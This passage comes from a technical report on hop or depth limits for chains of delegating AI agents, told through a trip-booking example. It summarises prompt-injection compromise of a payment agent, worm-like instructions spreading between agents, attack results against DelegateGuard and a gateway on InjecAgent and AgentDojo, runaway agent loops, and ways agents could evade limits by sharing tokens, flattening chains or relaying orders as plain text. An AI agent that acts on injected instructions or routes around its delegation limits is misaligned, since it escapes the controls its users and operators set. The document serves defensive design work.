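| 4 | 1,856 bytes | 0.379 ms | 2,072 bytes | 0.625 ms |
| 5 | 2,196 bytes | 0.447 ms | 2,448 bytes | 0.745 ms |

Token size and verification time both grow roughly linearly with the number of delegations. A token would reach the common 8 KB limit on web headers after about 20 delegations. Each delegation adds about 0.07 milliseconds in Python and 0.11 in Rust. Suresh and Gao measured similarly small delays, with a median of 0.15 milliseconds for a chain of three levels. At these speeds, verifiers do not need a depth limit as low as 5 to protect them from excessive computation.

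The language models take far longer than the token checks. Prakash also timed ten runs in which one agent delegated a task to another, both using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The average run took 2,749 milliseconds, of which AIP accounted for 2.35, or 0.086%. The first agent's model call took about 1.0 seconds and the second agent's about 1.7. Another agent of similar speed would add at least a second of model time but only about a tenth of a millisecond of checking. There is good reason to avoid unnecessary agents, but nearly all the time saved comes from running fewer models rather than from checking shorter tokens.

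Neither prototype's tests measured whether agents perform worse as the chain gets longer, but the way Claude Code delegates work gives some reason to expect that they do. An ordinary subagent does not see the earlier conversation. It receives a task description written by the agent above it, so a restriction that Alice mentioned to the planning agent reaches the payment agent only if both the planning agent and the booking agent repeat it. Standing project instructions are less likely to get lost, because most subagents load them directly from a file.

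If each agent independently had a 95% chance of passing on a restriction, the restriction would survive three handovers 86% of the time and five handovers 77% of the time. The 95% is illustrative, and the real rate may be much higher or lower. A fork avoids this loss by inheriting the full conversation, but it must also process the whole history, including output that subagents normally keep separate.

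## What would a hop limit stop in a chain of AI agents, and what would it miss?

A hop limit can stop agents from delegating forever, but it does little about most other failures in a chain. Six of those other failures could spoil Alice's trip.

| Failure | Effect of a depth limit | Control that does better |
|---|---|---|
| An agent keeps starting others | Prevents an endless chain, but not a loop | Budget for the whole task |
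| A sub-agent has more authority than it needs | None | Attenuation |
| An attacker controls an agent deep in the chain | Reduces the damage slightly | Attenuation, expiry and a live check with a server |
| Nobody can tell who decided what | Almost none | A signed record of each hop |
| Repeated summaries distort Alice's wishes | Reduces the number of summaries | Constraints written into the credential |
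| One agent delegates to very many others | Shrinks the tree, but not its width | A budget that all the agents share |

### Runaway work

Suppose the booking agent passes its whole task to a second booking agent, which passes it to a third. *LCM* (Ehrlich and Blackman, 2026) describes this hazard as an infinite chain of agents that never do any work. A depth limit stops the chain without anyone having to understand the task.

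Ehrlich and Blackman's own system has no depth limit. When a sub-agent wants to start another, it must state which work it will hand over and which it will keep, and the software rejects the request if the sub-agent keeps nothing. They argue that the task therefore shrinks at each level until some agent has to do it, and they saw no runaway delegation in their tests. But the agent describes its own share in words, so a confused booking agent could keep "checking the result" and hand over everything else, and so could every agent after it. A hop limit is cruder, but it would end that chain at a fixed depth however the agents described their work.

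Runaway work often needs no chain, so a hop limit can miss it. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) reports a scan of 6,549 agent projects that found endless-loop failures in 47. In one example, a planner keeps requesting a plan from its model until the program can read the answer. This loop adds no hops, and it has no timeout and no cap on retries or tokens. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes two agents that kept replying to each other, also without adding a hop, until their owner panicked and took one down.

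A budget would stop all of these. In *Bounded Autonomy* (2026), a gateway handles every call to a model or tool, gives each step of the task a one-time token allowance and tracks what the agent uses.

### Too much authority

A depth limit makes no difference if the planning agent gives the booking agent access to Alice's whole account when 400 euros would do.

Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, measured the effects of such mistakes. DelegateGuard is a program outside the language model that checks each action against a grant. The grant lists the purpose, data types, permitted operations, where the data may go and the remaining delegation depth. They ran the same 45 scripted attacks against grants with different mistakes.

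| Mistake in the grant | Successful attacks out of 45 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| One unnecessary external destination | 30 |
| Extra types of data | 0 |
| An unnecessary operation | 0 |
| Extra delegation depth | 0 |

Extra depth was harmless because no agent could give another a destination it lacked itself, so a longer chain could not reach any new destinations. However, the attacks tried to send data outside, widen an agent's authority or act after the user had cancelled the task. They were not designed to exploit long chains.

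### A compromised agent

Suppose an attacker takes over the payment agent through hostile text in an airline's invoice. If the agent has no hops left, it can't delegate to an accomplice, but it can still misuse the 310 euros it is authorized to spend, or share its key. Without a hop limit, it could delegate to accomplices, but attenuation would limit each accomplice's token to the same 310 euros and the same airline. The hop limit adds a little protection when attenuation works, and more when somebody has granted too much authority.

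Expiry limits how long the attacker has, but Surapani and colleagues point out that a token can outlive its task. A live check for revoked grants closes that gap. In five of Tran-Truong and colleagues' tests, the user cancelled the task and a sub-agent then tried to finish it. An ordinary allow-list let all five attempts through because the destination was still on the list. DelegateGuard blocked all five because it checks whether anyone has revoked a grant further up the chain.

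Attenuation also misses some leaks. In a longer test with a small language model, DelegateGuard reduced the number of attacked runs that leaked data from 38 to 9 out of 45. All nine remaining leaks went through code review comments, which the agents had permission to write and outsiders could read. The program checks where data goes but not what a message contains. A shorter chain would not have stopped these leaks, since the last agent needed that permission to do its job.

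### Lost records

Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their systems. They consider an action with a valid credential but no traceable human sponsor more dangerous than one with no credential, because it looks legitimate.

A depth limit does little to show which agent acted. If Alice's three agents share one API key, the bank can't tell them apart, and it couldn't if there were only two. A shorter chain gives an investigator fewer logs to match, but the investigator still needs a record of each hop that the agents can't alter. A server can keep that record, or the agents can sign it as they go.

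### Distorted instructions

Alice's request for a refundable fare could get lost in the summaries that agents write for one another. Surapani and colleagues write that context may be "compressed, transformed, or lost" at each hop. A depth limit reduces the number of hops where this can happen.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates this with a steady loss of 3% per hop, which compounds to 26.3% after ten agents. But some evidence suggests the rate is not uniform.

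In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026), a main agent had to judge a claim from a forged file. When it read the file itself, it noticed that nothing showed where the file came from, and it almost never accepted the claim. In 180 cases where a weaker sub-agent read the file instead, the sub-agent's summary mentioned the missing source only 96 times, and the main agent accepted the claim 75 times. Delegation added no errors when the sub-agent was as strong as the main agent. A single hop to a weak model may therefore lose more information than several hops between strong ones.

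Other studies also describe problems at a single hop. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) gives the example of a research agent that sends another to look up GDP growth on the World Bank's website. The site's rules block the second agent, and the first may not learn this unless the second reports it. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026) found that agents often delegated without passing on the necessary information, though the recipient at least asked for clarification or stalled. A depth limit would not prevent these failures unless it banned delegation altogether.

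Important conditions are safer when they don't depend on the summaries. The 310-euro maximum applies no matter how many times the request is summarized, because it is in the payment agent's token and the bank checks it there. The "refundable" condition would also be preserved if the token had a field for it, or if each agent passed on Alice's original words.

### Wide fan-out

*EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer who receives credits from several service agents. Each agent stays within its own limit, but the combined credits exceed the company's cap. Similarly, ten booking agents with 400 euros each could overspend the planning agent's 1,500 euros.

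*Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, 2026) proposes a rule that would prevent this. The total an agent spends and passes to other agents must not exceed what it holds. Wang applies the rule to a budget for the risk of catastrophe, but it also works for money. With 1,500 euros, the planning agent could fund three booking agents at 400 euros each, but not a fourth. Somebody has to track the total, though, because an agent working offline could sign a fourth token and nobody would notice until the money ran out.

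Wang also models how risk grows in a tree of agents. In the model, each agent with authority to act has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe and passes authority to a random number of others. Wang calculated the total risk for trees of unlimited depth. The last two columns apply the same formula to trees that stop three or five levels below the first agent.

| Average number of agents that each one authorizes | No depth limit | Five levels | Three levels |
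|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| 1.0 | 9.7% | 2.9% | 2.0% |
| 1.4 | 51.9% | 7.5% | 3.4% |

A depth limit matters a great deal when agents delegate authority freely, but hardly at all when they delegate sparingly. A tree with no depth limit and an average of 0.6 delegations per agent is safer than one with three levels and an average of 1.4. These figures come from a simplified model, not from real agents, but they suggest that a company should first control who receives authority, and use a depth limit in case that control fails.

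Only agents that can do damage count in this model. Ten sandboxed agents that compare fares but can't make payments use computing time without adding to the risk. Wang would let agents start such helpers freely, within separate computing limits, and count against the risk budget only requests to do something irreversible. A simple hop counter treats a fare-comparison agent and a payment agent alike.

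### Arguments for a limit

The best argument for a depth limit is that it can be used without describing the task. Attenuation works only if someone has correctly listed what the booking agent needs, and one unnecessary destination on that list was enough for 30 of the 45 attacks on DelegateGuard to succeed. Checking a number also takes almost no time. DelegateGuard takes one or two microseconds to check an action against all its rules.

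A depth limit also tends to fail safely. If it is too low, the bank refuses the payment and Alice has no flight, whereas a spending limit that is too high may lose her money. A refusal halfway through a trip booking can still leave her with a hotel she can't cancel and no flight, so agents should find out the depth limit before they start.

The limit also makes it easier to trace an action back to its source. An investigator tracing a suspicious payment back to Alice will encounter no more agents than the limit allows. But finding everyone who received Alice's authority may still require searching a very large tree.

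The same difference matters for revocation. A system can check every grant above an agent before letting it act, as DelegateGuard does. Revoking the planning agent's grant then stops all its descendants, however many there are, without the system having to find and cancel each of their tokens. The depth limit bounds the number of grants to check.

### Can anyone choose the right number?

The SPKI designers dropped their hop count because they thought nobody could predict the right depth. Agents make prediction harder because they decide how to divide a task as they work. The best division also depends on the job. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) compared one agent with several at reconciling a ledger. Its model predicted that splitting the work would start to help at a task depth of 10, and splitting worked better than using one agent at 20, 50 and 100. (Task depth is a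 property of the job, not the number of hops.) A hop limit that suits a short ledger could therefore be too low for a long one.

But a company can set different limits for different kinds of task. It can observe how many hops its travel bookings normally take, set that limit one or two higher, and choose another limit for research. When a request exceeds the limit, the server can ask Alice to approve it instead of refusing outright. This works well for routine jobs, but the first limit for a new kind of task will be a guess.

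### Will agents work around it?

If the booking agent runs out of hops and shares its 400-euro token with the payment agent, the bank sees a shorter chain, but the payment agent has more authority than it needs and the record is wrong. This is a good reason not to set the limit too low. Tying each token to its holder's private key makes sharing harder, though the booking agent could still sign requests for the payment agent.

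Agents might also flatten the chain. The booking agent could report the price to the planning agent, which would then authorize the payment agent directly. The planning agent would have more to do, but it would see every payment, and the payment agent would be one hop closer to Alice, so this isn't obviously worse. Tran-Truong and colleagues tested a single sub-agent, a chain of agents and a pair with shared memory, and found that DelegateGuard's protection held in all three. If each agent has only the authority it needs, the shape of the chain seems to matter much less.

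### Instructions relayed as plain text

The most serious objection is that a token's counter tracks only delegation made with tokens. Suppose the booking agent has no hops left. It messages a travel company's payment agent, "Alice has approved 310 euros for this flight. Please pay." The company's agent has its own credential for the company's bank account, so it pays the airline and bills Alice later. The bank sees an ordinary payment by the company, and the counter doesn't change because Alice's token never left the booking agent.

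Surapani and colleagues separate the graph of who gave authority to whom from the graph of where information came from and where it can go. A hop limit counts steps in the first graph, but messages travel along the second. They also cite an experiment in which a malicious instruction copied itself from agent to agent like a worm. A hop limit wouldn't stop such a worm, because each agent uses credentials it already has.

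The company could reply that its payment agent should not act on messages alone. If the payment agent required a token that came from Alice, as the grid job starter required a delegated proxy, the booking agent would have to delegate to it, and the limit would apply. Surapani and colleagues also suggest requiring fresh authorization before an agent that has read untrusted content can change anything.

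This reply is convincing within one company, which can require all its agents to follow the rule and route their messages through a common checkpoint. It is much weaker between companies, whatever the hop limit. A travel company wants to take orders, and travel agents have always taken them by phone without asking for a chain of signatures.

### Bounded Agents: depth as one of six ceilings

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, published in August, treats depth as one part of a larger budget. When a task starts, the system sets six ceilings:

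- the number of hops;
- the total damage that actions could do, which Muruaga calls the blast radius;
- the number of irreversible effects;
- the sensitivity of the data;
- the mixing of different domains;
- the cost of computing.

An agent can't change these ceilings, and they can only stay the same or fall from one hop to the next. A gateway outside the model checks each action against them. It also checks the agent's identity, its permissions, any approval the action needs and whether the action fits the declared task. If the gateway can't write to the audit log, it blocks the action.

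The damage ceiling works like a gradual depth limit. Muruaga gives each resource a score from 0 to 1 and suggests multiplying the ceiling by 0.7 at each hop. If the ceiling starts at 1 and nobody has used any of it, the agents can reach these example resources from Muruaga's list.

| Hops from the person | Ceiling | Highest-scoring example within reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | Production database (0.88) |
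| 1 | 0.70 | Shared team document (0.40) |
| 2 | 0.49 | Shared team document (0.40) |
| 3 | 0.34 | Calendar entry (0.14) |
| 5 | 0.17 | Calendar entry (0.14) |
| 6 | 0.12 | None |

Agents further down the chain therefore lose the power to do serious harm before they lose all power, much as some X.509 counters remove a privilege without ending the chain. But the riskiest step often comes last, as it does on Alice's trip. Muruaga doesn't score a payment, but scores an external email, which is also hard to take back, at 0.78. For the payment agent to have a ceiling of 0.78 after three hops, the ceiling would have to start at about 2.3. The planning agent's ceiling would then be about 1.6, high enough for any action on the list.

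Muruaga proves that an agent's possible damage never exceeds that of the agent above it. The proof relies on shrinking permissions and on each agent inheriting the damage already counted against the budget. It doesn't use the depth ceiling, so it holds for a chain of any length. If nobody reduces the permissions or the budget, the tenth agent can do as much damage as the first.

Muruaga tested the design on 99 chains of two to eight hops, and the gateway correctly allowed 23 and blocked the other 76. In a separate set of attacks, it blocked an agent that acted beyond the depth ceiling. Like the depth test of AIP, this shows that the rule works as written but doesn't show whether it prevents harm.

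The larger tests used a single agent with tools, so the depth ceiling could hardly have affected the results. On InjecAgent, the gateway blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, mainly because it forbids some combinations of actions, such as reading private data and then sending something outside. When Muruaga removed one forbidden pair from the list, 39.9% of the attempts succeeded. The gateway failed to stop 60.4% of attacks that needed only one permitted action.

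Muruaga also inserted attackers' commands directly into 609 AgentDojo runs to simulate a model fully under an attacker's control. All attempts to send data or money out failed. The gateway cut the success rate of destructive attacks from 38.6% to 4.0%, and of manipulation, such as creating false calendar entries, from 90.5% to 12.1%. But it also lowered the completion rate for legitimate tasks, by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve risky actions and by 13.9 when nobody could. The gateway's memory covers only one session, so an attacker could still read a file in one session and send it in another.

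### Overlaying Governance: depth as an option

In *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, June 2026), a central database stores delegations as facts, such as "Alice delegates to the planning agent". When an agent wants to open a file, the server looks for an unbroken chain of delegations to the agent from a person who may open the file. It also checks that the agent has an active session in the right part of the organisation. If Alice withdraws her delegation to the planning agent, every chain that includes that delegation fails at the next check.

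Delegation with a depth bound, *K*, is one of six kinds of delegation that Ibrahim and Li describe. If *K* is 0, an agent can't delegate further, and if *K* is 1, the agent can delegate once. To enforce the bound, an administrator would replace the single relation "may act for Alice" with a separate relation for each level up to *K*. Ibrahim and Li leave the bound out of their main design. They don't need it to keep a search from running forever, because the database already has rules that prevent that.

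Ibrahim and Li's security argument doesn't depend on *K* either. They prove for chains of any depth that whenever an agent gets access, some person has the same permission, a valid chain connects that person to the agent, and the agent has a suitable session. The proof doesn't guarantee that authority shrinks along the chain, because they leave the exact narrowing rules to whoever writes the policy.

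Ibrahim and Li measured how fast checks ran after they added agents to models of Google Drive and Slack with up to about 786,000 stored relations. The median check stayed under 7 milliseconds, but the average rose to as much as 2.2 times that of the system without agents, because some checks were much slower than the rest. Part of the increase may come from the test, since only the version with agents handled updates as well as checks. The chains went at most two hops beyond the first agent, and no experiment used a depth bound.

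Agents could also easily satisfy such a bound by flattening the chain, because the database needs only one valid route to an agent. If *K* ruled out the payment agent because the booking agent had delegated to it, the planning agent could delegate to the payment agent directly, and the next check would succeed.
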